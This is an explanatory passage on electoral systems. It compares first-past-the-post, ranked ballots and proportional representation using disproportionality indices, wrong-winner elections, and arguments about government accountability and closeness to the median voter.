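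Alaska's repeal votes are an example. The state adopted ranked ballots in 2020 together with a primary open to all parties, from which the top four candidates advance. A repeal attempt in 2024 failed by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230. Another in 2026 failed by a much wider margin, but Percival explains that it would also have brought back party primaries and repealed rules on disclosing political donations. Some people may have voted against it mainly to keep the open primary or the disclosure rules.

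Opponents also gained a new argument during the 2026 campaign, when a retired teacher called Daniel J. Sullivan stood for the US Senate against the sitting Republican senator, Dan S. Sullivan. The *New York Times* reported that operatives aligned with Peltola, the senator's Democratic opponent, had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator. Peltola denied any part in this, and the teacher said his candidacy was legitimate.

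A decoy like this is more dangerous under first-past-the-post, where a confused voter cannot rank a second choice. The decoy made no difference here, because Peltola won outright. Gooding (2026) reports in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* that she took 50.1 per cent of first preferences to the senator's 45.8. The new governor also won a majority of first preferences. Only the House race needed transfers, and Begich, who had led with 47.5 per cent, won it by 51.35 per cent to 48.65. First-past-the-post would have elected the same three people on these ballots.

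## How votes become seats in a legislature

Under first-past-the-post, each district elects its own member of the legislature, and the overall result can be strange even when the result in each district is fair. Suppose that P and Q are the only parties standing in three districts of 100 voters each.

| District | Votes for P | Votes for Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | 49 | P |
| Second | 51 | 49 | P |
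| Third | 10 | 90 | Q |
| Total | 112 | 188 | P wins two seats, Q wins one |

P wins two of the three seats with 37 per cent of the votes because the seats are filled district by district. Each district has only two candidates, so there is no vote splitting and every winner has a majority. Instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and Condorcet methods would all elect the same three people.

### Surplus votes, losing votes and geography

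A candidate needs one more vote than the runner-up to win a district. Any further votes for the winner are surplus, and votes for losing candidates elect nobody. P needed 50 votes in each of the first two districts, so 100 of its 112 votes were effective, 2 were surplus and 10 went to a losing candidate. Q needed only 11 votes to win the third district but received 90. Of its 188 votes, 11 were effective, 79 were surplus and 98 went to losing candidates.

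P would have won no seats if the same 112 votes had been spread evenly, as 37, 37 and 38, and one seat if 90 had been in one district and 11 in each of the others. A party with 37 per cent of the vote can therefore win none, one or two of these three seats, depending only on where its supporters live.

This pattern can result from unfair boundaries or simply from where voters live. Miori and Green point out that in the British elections of 2015, 2017 and 2019, Labour's votes were concentrated in cities where it was already likely to win.

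An even spread of votes across constituencies helps a party that is ahead and hurts one that is slightly behind. In 2015 the Scottish National Party (SNP) won half the votes in Scotland and 56 of its 59 seats. In 2024 it won 30 per cent of the votes, only 5 points less than Labour, but took 9 of the 57 seats while Labour took 37. The SNP came second in every seat it did not win (Simpson 2024, *Four striking general election outcomes*). The Liberal Democrats won 6 Scottish seats with 10 per cent of the vote because their supporters were concentrated in a few places.

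### The cube rule

When only two parties matter and their supporters are spread in similar ways, first-past-the-post tends to exaggerate the winner's lead by a fairly regular amount. The cube rule, which dates from a 1909 report on British elections, puts this in a formula:

seats for A / seats for B = (votes for A / votes for B)³

A party that leads by 52 per cent to 48 should win about 56 per cent of the seats, and one that leads by 55 to 45 should win about 65 per cent. Near an even split, each extra percentage point of the vote adds roughly three points to a party's share of the seats.

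The size of the exaggeration depends on how much districts differ. The leading party would win every seat if every district voted exactly like the whole country, while a small national swing would change no seats if every district were safe for one side. The cube rule fits countries between these extremes, where a moderate number of districts are close enough for a small swing to tip them.

It predicted the division of seats between the two largest parties exactly or to within one seat at many New Zealand elections between the 1940s and 1993. But it cannot account for one party's votes being spread more efficiently across districts than the other's. In the three districts above, it would give P about 17 per cent of the seats instead of 67. In the 2012 elections to the US House of Representatives, the Democrats won more votes than the Republicans but only 201 of the 435 seats.

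The cube rule fails when there are many parties. If seats in Britain's 2024 election had followed the cubes of the parties' vote shares, Reform UK would have won about 34 and the Liberal Democrats about 21, but they actually won 5 and 72 respectively. A small party wins seats only where it comes first, and its national vote share does little to predict whether it will come first anywhere.

### Britain in 2024

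Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024 with just under 34 per cent of the vote. The Gallagher index, which the political scientist Michael Gallagher introduced in 1991, puts a number on such a mismatch:

Gallagher index = √(½ × [(s₁ − v₁)² + (s₂ − v₂)² + … + (sₙ − vₙ)²])

In the formula, s is a party's percentage of the seats and v is its percentage of the votes. Squaring the differences makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. The table applies the formula to the five largest parties.

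| Party | Votes (%) | Seats | Seats (%) | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 33.7 | 411 | 63.2 | +29.5 | 870.3 |
| Conservatives | 23.7 | 121 | 18.6 | −5.1 | 26.0 |
| Reform UK | 14.3 | 5 | 0.8 | −13.5 | 182.3 |
| Liberal Democrats | 12.2 | 72 | 11.1 | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| Greens | 6.7 | 4 | 0.6 | −6.1 | 37.2 |

The squares add up to 1,117, and the square root of half that is 23.6. Including the remaining parties would barely change the result. The Electoral Reform Society also gives 23.6, and puts the previous British record at 20.6, in 1983, when an alliance of Liberals and Social Democrats won a quarter of the vote and 23 of the 650 seats.

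Labour's vote share rose by only 1.6 points between 2019 and 2024, yet its seats more than doubled, from 202. Because turnout fell, it received about 560,000 fewer votes in Great Britain than in 2019. Miori and Green attribute the result mainly to where the votes were cast. The share of Labour's votes that went to losing candidates fell from half in 2019 to 22 per cent in 2024.

They also count 45 per cent of Labour's 2024 votes as surplus and 33 per cent as effective, but they seem to have swapped the two figures. A surplus of 45 per cent would be 4.4 million votes. The Electoral Reform Society counted 4.6 million surplus votes for all parties together, which would leave the 239 winners from other parties with an average majority of less than 1,000. The society also classed nearly half of Labour's votes as decisive, which fits 45 per cent being the effective share.

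Labour's votes became more efficient partly because, among the seats it already held, it tended to lose votes in the safe ones and gain them in the vulnerable ones. Tactical voting on the left and the split on the right also helped. Miori and Green report that 77 per cent of Reform UK's voters had voted Conservative in 2019, and Labour took a handful of Conservative seats even though its share there fell. In Scotland, where the British and Scottish governments were both unpopular, Labour's share rose by 16.7 points in seats that were mostly close.

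These advantages could easily disappear. In 2015 Labour's vote share rose by 1.5 points, almost the same as in 2024, but it lost 26 seats. They could also pass to another party. A 2025 YouGov model cited by the Electoral Reform Society projected that Reform UK would win about 42 per cent of the seats with 26 per cent of the vote.

The winners in the three-district example all had majorities, but only 96 of the 650 candidates elected in 2024 did, and 266 had less than 40 per cent of the vote. Ranked ballots might therefore have changed many results, but they would not necessarily have made each party's overall share of seats more proportional to its votes.

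An exactly proportional House of Commons would have had about 221 Labour members, 156 Conservatives, 91 from Reform UK, 78 Liberal Democrats and 45 Greens, according to the BBC's *Biggest-ever gap between number of votes and MPs hits Reform and Greens*. This is a rough benchmark, because people might have voted differently under another system. Renwick, in *The performance of the electoral system*, adds that tactical voting and targeted campaigns had already shaped the national totals, so they don't show each party's fair share. This is a sound objection to treating the Gallagher index as an exact measure of unfairness, but tactical voting and targeted campaigns can hardly account for a gap of nearly 30 points.

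### Scores under different systems

The next table uses Gallagher's own scores, from Trinity College Dublin's *Election indices*. It gives the lowest, highest and average score for each of nine countries over five consecutive elections.

| Country | System | Elections | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | First-past-the-post | 1999–2019 | 12.3–21.7 | 18.6 |
| Barbados | First-past-the-post | 2003–2022 | 1.9–28.9 | 18.0 |
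| Canada | First-past-the-post | 2008–2021 | 10.1–13.4 | 12.0 |
| Australia | Instant-runoff voting | 2010–2022 | 9.5–16.7 | 12.3 |
| Czechia | Party lists | 2006–2021 | 5.7–10.3 | 7.6 |
| Belgium | Party lists | 2003–2019 | 3.4–5.2 | 4.2 |
| Austria | Party lists | 2006–2019 | 1.9–3.7 | 2.9 |
| Denmark | Party lists | 2007–2022 | 0.7–2.4 | 1.2 |
| Bolivia | Mixed-member proportional | 2002–2020 | 2.6–5.5 | 4.2 |

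These countries are not a random sample, but the difference between single-member districts and proportional systems is large. Australia uses ranked ballots, but its scores were no lower than Canada's.

Proportionality under first-past-the-post can also vary widely from one election to the next. Barbados had a nearly proportional result in 2013, but the same party won all 30 seats in both 2018 and 2022. Its parliament is very small, which makes extreme results more likely.

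How closely seats match votes in a proportional system depends partly on its threshold and its number of list seats. Czechia has a threshold of 5 per cent for a single party, and in 2021 about a fifth of the votes went to parties that won no seats. Mixed systems need enough list seats to correct the district results. New Zealand, where about 50 of the 120 or so seats are list seats, has mostly had disproportionality scores below 5 since its reform. Wales had 20 list seats out of 60, and its score in 2021 was 10.1.

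### Canada in 2025

First-past-the-post can produce a fairly proportional result when most people vote for two parties and both have well-placed support. In April 2025 the Canadian results were:

| Party | Votes (%) | Seats out of 343 | Seats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 43.8 | 169 | 49.3 |
| Conservatives | 41.3 | 144 | 42.0 |
| Bloc Québécois | 6.3 | 22 | 6.4 |
| New Democrats | 6.3 | 7 | 2.0 |
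| Greens | 1.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The Gallagher index for this election is about 5, which is lower than in any of the five Czech elections. The two leading parties' combined share of the vote was the highest since 1958, according to Policy Options, a Canadian magazine. Geography still made a large difference to the smaller parties. The Bloc and the New Democrats received almost the same number of votes, but the Bloc, whose votes were all in Quebec, won three times as many seats.

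The result was also less decisive than defenders of first-past-the-post might expect, since the Liberals fell three seats short of a majority with nearly 44 per cent of the vote. The Electoral Reform Society's *First Past the Post has played havoc with Canadian federal elections* reports that they had won 54.4 per cent of the seats with 39.5 per cent of the vote ten years earlier, and that the Conservatives had won 53.9 per cent of the seats with 39.6 per cent of the vote in 2011. A party can therefore gain more than 4 points of vote share and lose its majority, because how much the system exaggerates its lead depends on how its opponents' votes are divided.

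### Do ranked ballots make a parliament proportional?

Australia is the best test of this because it elects its House of Representatives by instant-runoff voting in single-member districts. In May 2025 Labor won 94 of the 150 seats with 34.6 per cent of first preferences. The Coalition of the Liberal and National parties won 43 with 31.8 per cent, and the Greens won one with 12.2 per cent. Labor gained 17 seats with a share only about 2 points higher than in 2022, according to the Australian Election Study's *The 2025 Australian Federal Election*.

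*Let's not praise the Australian electoral system too much*, an article on the election analysis site The Tally Room, estimated Australia's Gallagher score at 22 while votes were still being counted. The final figures give about the same score. Britain's is close, at 23.6, so ranking candidates did not make Australia's seats proportional to its votes.

One could object that first preferences are the wrong measure for a ranked ballot. Australian officials also publish a two-party count, which gives each vote to Labor or the Coalition, whichever the voter ranked higher. Labor won this count by 55.2 per cent to 44.8, so most voters preferred a Labor government to a Coalition one. We can't tell from Labour's third of the British vote whether most voters there preferred a Labour government to a Conservative one. Ranking candidates is therefore an improvement on marking only one, for a country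 that wants its election to settle which of two large parties governs.

Labor's majority of the two-party vote does not show that a majority wanted it to govern alone. Someone who ranked the Greens first and Labor second may have preferred a parliament in which Labor needed Green support. Transfers turn a contest among many parties into something closer to a contest between two, and single-member districts then magnify the winner's lead, as the cube rule describes. For a party with 55.2 per cent of the two-party vote, the rule predicts about 65 per cent of the seats, and Labor won 63 per cent.

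The Tally Room calculated that 41.3 per cent of Australians gave their first preference to the candidate who won their seat. First-past-the-post would have raised this figure slightly.

Tasmania's state elections help to separate the effect of ranking candidates from the effect of the number of seats per district. Tasmanians also rank candidates, but each district elects several members through a form of the single transferable vote. The 2024 election had a Gallagher score of 3.5. More than 60 per cent of voters gave their first preference to a winning candidate, and 88 per cent voted for a party that won a seat in their district. This is not a controlled comparison, because the elections and parties differ, but the results are consistent with the three-district example.

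### Wales changes to party lists

In May 2026, Wales replaced its mixed-member proportional system for electing the Senedd, its parliament, with closed party lists in 16 districts of six seats each, partly to make results more proportional. Hayman and Jenkins (2026) report in *Senedd Election 2026*, a briefing for the Senedd, that the Gallagher index of disproportionality fell only from 10.1 to 9.5.

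Each Welsh district uses the D'Hondt method, which awards seats one at a time. For each seat, officials divide a party's votes by one more than the number of seats it has already won, and the party with the highest result takes the seat. In Afan Ogwr Rhondda, the count for the three leading parties was:

| Seat | Plaid Cymru | Reform UK | Labour | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,538 | 22,345 | 11,123 | Plaid Cymru |
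| 2 | 12,269 | 22,345 | 11,123 | Reform UK |
| 3 | 12,269 | 11,173 | 11,123 | Plaid Cymru |
| 4 | 8,179 | 11,173 | 11,123 | Reform UK |
| 5 | 8,179 | 7,448 | 11,123 | Labour |
| 6 | 8,179 | 7,448 | 5,562 | Plaid Cymru |

Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, won half the seats with 37 per cent of the vote. The other parties and candidates together won nearly 13 per cent of the vote but no seats. In a six-seat district, a party is guaranteed a seat only if it wins more than a seventh of the vote, or about 14.3 per cent, though it may win one with less. The Greens did not reach 14.3 per cent in any district.

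The national totals add up sixteen such counts. The last column of the next table shows what the same method would have produced if all 96 seats had been filled in a single national district.

| Party | Votes (%) | Seats won | Seats (%) | Seats in one national district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid Cymru | 35.4 | 43 | 44.8 | 36 |
| Reform UK | 29.3 | 34 | 35.4 | 29 |
| Labour | 11.1 | 9 | 9.4 | 11 |
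| Conservatives | 10.7 | 7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Greens | 6.7 | 2 | 2.1 | 6 |
| Liberal Democrats | 4.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 4 |

The Gallagher index would then have been about 2. Nearly all of the distortion in 2026 therefore came from using small districts. The D'Hondt method slightly favours large parties, and repeating it in sixteen small districts multiplied that advantage.

Most of the distortion was between parties with similar politics. Cardiff University's *The Senedd election result* groups Labour, Plaid Cymru, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens as a progressive bloc, which won about 58 per cent of the vote and 57 per cent of the seats.

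Wales's new system is only a little more proportional than its old mixed system, but far more proportional than first-past-the-post. Each of the 16 districts combines two of the 32 constituencies that Wales uses for elections to the British parliament. Labour won 27 of those 32 constituencies in 2024 with 37 per cent of the Welsh vote, a result with a Gallagher score of about 38. The parties' support had changed a great deal by 2026, but no plausible change in support would explain most of the difference in proportionality between the two elections.

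The new system was also unfamiliar. Hayman and Jenkins cite a pre-election survey in which 88 per cent of people asked about the system answered incorrectly or did not know.

### When the party with fewer votes wins

In the three-district example, P wins the most seats although Q has far more votes. Political scientists call this a wrong-winner election. The table gives six real cases, all under first-past-the-post.

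| Election | Most votes | Seats for that party | Most seats | Seats for that party | All seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1951 | Labour, 48.8% | 295 | Conservatives, 48.0% | 321 | 625 |
| Britain, February 1974 | Conservatives, 37.9% | 297 | Labour, 37.2% | 301 | 635 |
| New Zealand, 1978 | Labour, 40.4% | 40 | National, 39.8% | 51 | 92 |
| New Zealand, 1981 | Labour, 39.0% | 43 | National, 38.8% | 47 | 92 |
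| Canada, 2019 | Conservatives, 34.3% | 121 | Liberals, 33.1% | 157 | 338 |
| Canada, 2021 | Conservatives, 33.7% | 119 | Liberals, 32.6% | 160 | 338 |

In 1951 and in both New Zealand elections, the party that came second in votes won a majority of the seats. The other three elections produced minority governments.

A party that wins the most votes can still win fewer seats than a rival, usually because it wins some districts by far more votes than it needs. This happened to the Canadian Conservatives in 2019, when they won 69 per cent of the vote in Alberta and 33 of its 34 seats. They could have lost hundreds of thousands of votes there without losing many seats, while the Liberals won many closer races in Ontario and Quebec.

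The two parties were never more than 1.2 points apart in these elections, and some of the totals are slightly misleading. In 1951 four Ulster Unionists, who were allied with the Conservatives, ran unopposed, so nobody voted in their constituencies. That lowered the Conservative total, though Labour led by about 231,000 votes nationwide.

Wrong winners also occur under other voting methods. In Australia's 1998 election, held under preferential voting, the Coalition won 80 of 148 seats although Labor won the two-party count by 51 per cent to 49. Any system of single-member districts can produce such a result, because it depends on how each party's votes are spread across districts rather than how they are counted within each one.

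### Should elections mirror opinion or choose a government?

Defenders of first-past-the-post can reply that proportionality is the wrong standard for a parliamentary election, because a parliament has to support a government and a country can have only one government at a time. According to Renwick, advocates of the system think its greatest benefit is that voters decide who governs, rather than parties negotiating after the election. On this view, exaggerating the leading party's advantage is useful because it turns a modest lead in votes into a working majority.

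This is a serious argument, and a high Gallagher score does not refute it. Proportional seats do not guarantee proportional power either. In the earlier example, where three parties hold 40, 33 and 27 seats, any two can form a majority, so the smallest may have as much bargaining power as the largest, although far fewer people voted for it.

The argument requires that voters choose the government. Renwick sees a problem with this in the 2024 election, when Labour won a large majority with barely a third of the vote and the support of only 20.1 per cent of eligible electors. A defender can answer that Labour had the strongest claim to govern because it finished 10 points ahead of the next party.

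That answer does not work for a wrong-winner election. If the purpose is to let voters choose between two possible governments, the party with more votes should win, and in 1951 it lost. This objection is more damaging than a complaint about proportionality because it judges first-past-the-post by its defenders' own standard.

Defenders of first-past-the-post have two reasonable responses to elections in which the party with the most votes lost. First, parties campaign for seats, not national votes, so the vote totals might have been different if they had decided the result. Second, when many people vote for smaller parties, a majority would not necessarily prefer the party with the most votes to its main rival. In Canada in 2019, most New Democrats probably preferred the Liberals to the Conservatives, so the Liberals may have been the right winner, though ballots that record only one choice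 cannot confirm this. The second response is weakest for Britain's 1951 election, when the two main parties took almost 97 per cent of the vote.

Wrong winners, where the party with the most votes does not win the most seats, are uncommon. Britain has had two in its 22 general elections since 1945. A fair count matters most when the vote is nearly tied, though a system that picks the wrong party only then may still be acceptable. The errors were also not random. New Zealand's Labour Party and Canada's Conservatives each lost two elections in a row despite winning the most votes, which suggests a lasting geographical bias in each country.

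A country that wants elections to produce a clear winner can also give the leading party extra seats. Greece elects most of its parliament proportionally and gives a bonus of up to 50 of the 300 seats to the party with the most votes nationwide. In June 2023 New Democracy won a majority of 158 seats with 40.6 per cent of the vote. Such a bonus also exaggerates the winner's lead, but it always goes to the party with the most votes.

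## Who governs and whether voters can remove them

The main political defence of first-past-the-post is that it usually gives one party a majority of seats. Voters therefore know before the election which parties could govern. Afterwards they know which party to hold responsible, and they can remove it at the next election.

### Popper's day of judgement

In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an essay for *The Economist*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) argued that it is more useful to ask how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed than to ask who should rule. He thought political thinkers since Plato had been wrong to focus on the second question. Democracy lets people remove bad rulers peacefully because a majority vote can dismiss the government. It doesn't require believing that the people themselves rule, which Popper thought they do nowhere.

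This change of question removes the usual reason for proportional representation, which is that the people rule through their representatives and parliament should therefore mirror their opinions as closely as possible. If elections exist to dismiss bad governments, proportional representation has to be justified by its effects, which Popper thought were devastating. He argued that proportional systems produce more parties and so more coalitions, in which no partner is fully responsible for anything. Voters come to see a party's loss of 5 or 10 per cent of the vote as a dip in popularity, not a guilty verdict. A party that loses its majority can often stay in office by finding a small partner, whose influence is then far greater than its share of the vote.

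Popper also believed that two-party systems make parties learn. A party that loses to its only rival has to ask what it did wrong, and after two or three defeats its search for new ideas may become frantic. In a multiparty system, a party that loses a few seats may still be in government, so it has less reason to change. Popper was more cautious in an earlier version of the essay, *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987), where he did not advise every democracy to give up proportional representation and admitted that similar things can happen without it.

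Rosenbluth and Shapiro (2018), in *Responsible Parties*, argue for two large parties. According to a review in the *Journal of Democracy*, *Are Strong Parties the Answer?*, they think narrow interests can capture weak parties and pass the cost of their policies on to most voters. For instance, a farmers' party with 8 per cent of the vote can demand subsidies that the other 92 per cent pay for. A party that needs the support of half the country has more reason to consider that cost. The book recommends first-past-the-post in large and varied districts, party leaders who can enforce discipline in parliament, and a formal role for the opposition.

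These two defences of first-past-the-post conflict over party discipline. Popper wanted members of parliament to answer to their constituents and to vote against their party when they judged it necessary, and he objected to proportional representation partly because it ties them to a party. Rosenbluth and Shapiro want disciplined parties, because voters can't hold a party responsible for a programme that its own members may block. Their version fits the accountability argument better, because a single-party government whose members often rebel can blame them much as a coalition party blames its partners.

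### The case for bargaining

The political scientist G. Bingham Powell contrasted two views of elections in *Elections as Instruments of Democracy* (2000). In the majoritarian view, an election gives power to one team, and voters judge it later. In the proportional view, an election chooses representatives who bargain on behalf of all voters, so people whose party finishes third are still represented in the bargaining. Arend Lijphart defended the proportional view in *Patterns of Democracy* (1999, updated in 2012), which compared 36 democracies. He argued that a government should rest on as many people as possible rather than a bare majority, and first-past-the-post often gives power to a party with less than majority support. According to *What the Evidence Says*, a summary by the Canadian campaign group Fair Voting BC, Lijphart also found that people in proportional systems were more satisfied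 with their democracy even when their own party was out of power.

Supporters of this view can reply to Popper that although sharing power makes blame harder to assign, it also lets a coalition partner stop a bad policy before it does any harm. Voters who object to a single-party government may have to wait four or five years for the next election.

There is still no agreed test of which parliament represents voters best. Kam argues in *Representation, Accountability and Electoral Systems* that the lack of such a test, rather than an unavoidable trade-off between representation and accountability, is the basic difficulty in comparing electoral systems. The accountability argument is easier to test because each of its steps is a claim about what happens after elections.

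### How often one party wins a majority

The first step in the argument is that first-past-the-post gives one party a majority of seats. The table shows how often one party has won a majority in several parliaments, counting Germany's two allied Christian Democratic parties as one.

| Country and system | Elections | One party won a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, first-past-the-post | 22 (1945–2024) | 19 |
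| New Zealand, first-past-the-post | 17 (1946–1993) | 17 |
| Canada, first-past-the-post | 23 (1957–2025) | 11 |
| India, first-past-the-post | 10 (1989–2024) | 2 |
| New Zealand, mixed-member proportional | 10 (1996–2023) | 1 |
| Germany, mixed-member proportional | 21 (1949–2025) | 1 |
| South Africa, party lists | 7 (1994–2024) | 6 |

The usual pattern is clear in Britain, Germany and New Zealand, but Canada has followed it only about half the time, and India has mostly had coalitions or minority governments since 1989. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, cites India and South Africa as reasons not to assume that a voting system will produce a particular kind of government. In South Africa, the African National Congress won a majority of the vote at six elections in a row, so proportional representation gave it a majority of seats. It lost that majority in 2024 with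 about 40 per cent of the vote, a share that has often won a majority of seats in Britain or Canada.

First-past-the-post makes single-party government much more likely where two national parties dominate. Where regional parties are strong, as in India, voters may have to wait while parties negotiate a coalition, as they would under proportional representation. Indian parties often form alliances before an election, so voters at least know which parties intend to govern together, but parties in proportional systems can do the same.

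### How long governments last

Single-party majority governments usually outlast coalitions, but coalitions vary widely in how long they last. Italy had about 50 governments between 1946 and 1994, nearly all of that time under a proportional system. Germany had eight chancellors between 1949 and 2021. Forming a coalition can also take a long time. Belgium went 541 days without a regular government in 2010 and 2011, although a caretaker government kept the country running.

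A single-party majority doesn't guarantee steady leadership either. Between 2016 and 2024, Germany changed chancellor once, while Britain changed prime minister five times, only once through a general election. Andy Burnham also became prime minister between elections. British voters still knew which party was in charge throughout, which matters most for the accountability argument, but they had not chosen all of its leaders.

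### How often elections remove governments

Popper's test is whether voters can dismiss a government. In Britain, 9 of the 22 elections from 1945 to 2024 replaced every governing party. In Germany, only the 1998 election has done so. At every other change of chancellor, at least one party from the old government stayed on in the new one. Italian governments fell constantly, but the Christian Democrats belonged to every one from 1946 to 1994, and voters could not remove them. These are serious examples in Popper's favour.

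Sweden has a proportional system, yet it replaced its whole government at 7 of the 14 elections from 1976 to 2022. Its parties have mostly stood in a left bloc and a right bloc, so a small shift of votes between them can replace the whole government. Before 1976, though, the Social Democrats had governed almost without a break for 44 years.

*The Electoral System, the Party System and Accountability in Parliamentary Government* (Kam, Bertelli and Held, 2020) tested this explanation on 400 parliamentary elections between 1948 and 2012. It found that proportional systems held governments to account as well as majoritarian ones did when the parties formed two distinct blocs, but not when the blocs were weak. With two distinct blocs, governing parties have fewer ways to stay in power by forming a new coalition with parties close to them on the political spectrum.

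For example, a left party with 38 of 100 seats might govern with a centre party that has 22, while a right party with 40 is in opposition. At the next election, the left falls to 31 seats, the centre falls to 21 and the right rises to 48. The governing parties have lost 8 seats but still have a majority, with 52, so they can stay in office. If the centre prefers to join the right, the left loses office but the centre stays in government. If the centre had promised to work only with the left, voters could have removed both parties by taking 3 more seats from them.

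Kam and colleagues give good reason not to treat accountability as a property of first-past-the-post alone. They also show that changing the voting system may not have the effects reformers or defenders expect, because those effects also depend on how the parties are arranged.

First-past-the-post also has a weakness on Popper's own test. No British party has won a majority of the vote at any election since 1945, so governments have repeatedly stayed in office although most people voted for someone else. A governing party can even lose votes and keep power, which was Popper's complaint about proportional systems. In 1983 the Conservatives' share of the vote fell from 43.9 to 42.4 per cent, but their majority rose from 43 seats to 144 because their opponents were divided.

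### Does clear responsibility change how people vote?

Clear responsibility is only useful if voters act on it, for example by rewarding or punishing governments for the state of the economy, which is called economic voting. Powell and Guy Whitten compared 19 industrialised democracies in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993). They judged responsibility less clear where, among other things, a country had coalition or minority governments, weak party discipline, or an opposition with power in a second chamber or in committees. The economy affected the governing parties' vote more where responsibility was clearer.

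This supports the accountability argument, but coalition government was only part of the measure. Responsibility can also be unclear under first-past-the-post, as it is in the United States when one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress. Stronger economic voting does not always mean better judgement, since voters may punish a government for a worldwide recession it could not have prevented.

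### Measuring closeness to the median voter

Under the bargaining view, the test is how close a government's positions are to those of its citizens. Researchers usually place both on a left-right scale and measure the distance between the government and the median voter. They call a small distance ideological congruence. They use the median voter because Duncan Black showed that the median voter's position is a Condorcet winner, though this holds only if politics has a single dimension.

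Powell's *Representation in Context* describes two common ways to find the positions. One codes the policies in party manifestos and uses election results to estimate where the median voter stands, which requires strong assumptions about why people vote as they do. The other asks people in surveys to place themselves and the parties on the scale, so it depends on voters' impressions of parties.

The survey results vary widely within each group of countries. Among countries using first-past-the-post, the distance on a ten-point scale was 0.07 in Canada in 2004, 0.24 in Britain in 2005 and 1.68 in the United States in 2004. Among countries with proportional systems, it was 0.53 in Finland in 2003 and 2.18 in Denmark in 2001.

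Studies in the 1990s and early 2000s, by Powell and others, consistently found that governments in established democracies were closer to the median voter on average under proportional representation. In theory, governments should be close to the median voter under either system, because two parties competing for a majority should move towards that voter, and a coalition should usually include the party in the middle of parliament. In practice, the two parties converged at some elections but not at others.

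### Why the finding changed

Blais and Bodet, in *Does Proportional Representation Foster Closer Congruence Between Citizens and Policy Makers?* (2006), used surveys from 31 elections and found no overall difference between electoral systems in how closely governments matched citizens' views. They argued that proportional representation gives voters more parties to choose from, but that those parties are less centrist and so further from the typical voter. In their account, coalitions offset this by bringing the government back towards the middle.

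Golder and Stramski (2010), in *Ideological congruence and electoral institutions*, also found that governments in proportional systems were not substantially closer to citizens, although legislatures were more representative. Someone who thinks parliament's main task is to debate and amend laws may care more about the finding on legislatures.

Powell found that the new results differed partly because governments had changed, and not only because the studies measured positions differently, as researchers first suspected. The newer surveys began in the late 1990s, when governments elected in single-member districts had moved much closer to the median voter. Manifesto data from 84 elections in Australia, Britain, Canada, France and New Zealand show the same change. The average distance between governments and the median voter on a 100-point scale was about 15 in the first post-war decade, 8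 between 1956 and 1965, 16 between 1986 and 1995, and 6 between 1996 and 2003.

Powell's explanation is polarisation, meaning how far apart the parties are. Suppose the median voter is at 5 on a ten-point scale, and the left, centre and right parties have 40, 20 and 40 seats. In the last column, the government's position is the average of the two parties' positions, weighted by seats.

| Positions of left, centre and right | Distance if left or right governs alone | Distance if centre and right govern together |
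|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Polarisation moves both kinds of government away from the median voter, but it moves single-party governments further. In 327 elections since the Second World War, the effect of polarisation was about 1.7 times as large under single-member districts as under proportional representation. When Powell accounted for polarisation, the differences between decades in the five countries were no longer statistically significant.

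Britain has experienced both conditions. In 1983 Labour and the Conservatives stood about 70 points apart on the 100-point scale, and either would have formed a government at least 30 points from the median voter. By 2001 both parties stood close to the middle. Labour's move to the middle fits Popper's claim that defeat makes parties reform, but it was slow. After losing in 1979, the party first moved left, then lost three more elections before returning to office in 1997.

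Golder and Lloyd (2013), in *Re-evaluating the relationship between electoral rules and ideological congruence*, examined Powell's claim that the newer studies covered an unusual decade and that proportional systems still had the advantage overall. Powell's own evidence is also limited, because only five countries provide the long record for single-member districts, and two of them, Australia and France, don't use first-past-the-post.

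Later work has looked more closely at each step between votes and policy. Golder and Ferland's handbook chapter, *Electoral Systems and Citizen-Elite Ideological Congruence* (2018), points out that voting rules can affect what citizens want and how they vote, as well as which government forms. For example, right-wing parties govern more often under majoritarian rules. *Why do majoritarian systems benefit the right?* (2024) attributes this to middle-income voters, who fear that a left-wing party governing alone would put poorer voters first. Under proportional representation, they can hope that a coalition partner will restrain it. Surveys from New Zealand and other countries support this explanation.

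On average, first-past-the-post does not clearly produce governments further from the median voter than proportional systems do. But its results depend more on whether the large parties stay moderate, and coalitions give some protection against large parties that do not. If Powell is right about the cause, the advantage of proportional systems should return wherever the large parties move apart again.

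### New Zealand's decision to change

New Zealand offers the best test within one country, because it replaced first-past-the-post but kept much else the same. Its parliament has had only one chamber since 1951, so a party with a bare majority of seats could pass almost any law. The wrong-winner elections of 1978 and 1981, which the National Party won, gave Labour a reason to question the system. So did the results of Social Credit, a third party that won 21 per cent of the vote in 1981 but only 2 of the 92 seats.

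The Labour government elected in 1984 set up a Royal Commission, which judged voting systems against ten criteria, including fairness between parties, representation of minorities and effective government. Its 1986 report recommended a mixed-member proportional system. Neither large party was eager to adopt it.

Public anger then grew under governments of both main parties. Labour sold state companies and removed subsidies on a scale it had hardly discussed at the 1984 election. Voters removed it in 1990, but the new National government continued in the same direction, cut welfare benefits and broke a promise to abolish a surcharge on pensioners. Voters could identify the government and dismiss it, as Popper wanted, but because only two parties were able to win, this did not give them a different policy.

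In New Zealand's non-binding referendum of 1992, 85 per cent voted to change the electoral system, and 71 per cent of those choosing among four alternatives picked the mixed-member system. That system won the binding referendum of 1993 by 54 per cent to 46, after a well-funded campaign against reform.

### What happened after New Zealand's reform

The first mixed-member election, in 1996, seemed to confirm the warnings about coalitions. New Zealand First won 13 per cent of the vote after criticising the National government, negotiated with both large parties for about two months, and then joined National in coalition. Many of its supporters had expected it to choose Labour. The coalition collapsed in 1998 in a dispute over the sale of the government's share of Wellington's airport.

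The longer record is more favourable. Powell gives the example of New Zealand, where reform led to multiparty legislatures and coalition governments in place of two-party legislatures, but voters have changed the party that leads the government about as often as before.

| | First-past-the-post, 1946–1993 | Mixed-member system, 1996–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 17 | 10 |
| One party won a majority | 17 | 1 |
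| A different party led the next government | 7 | 4 |

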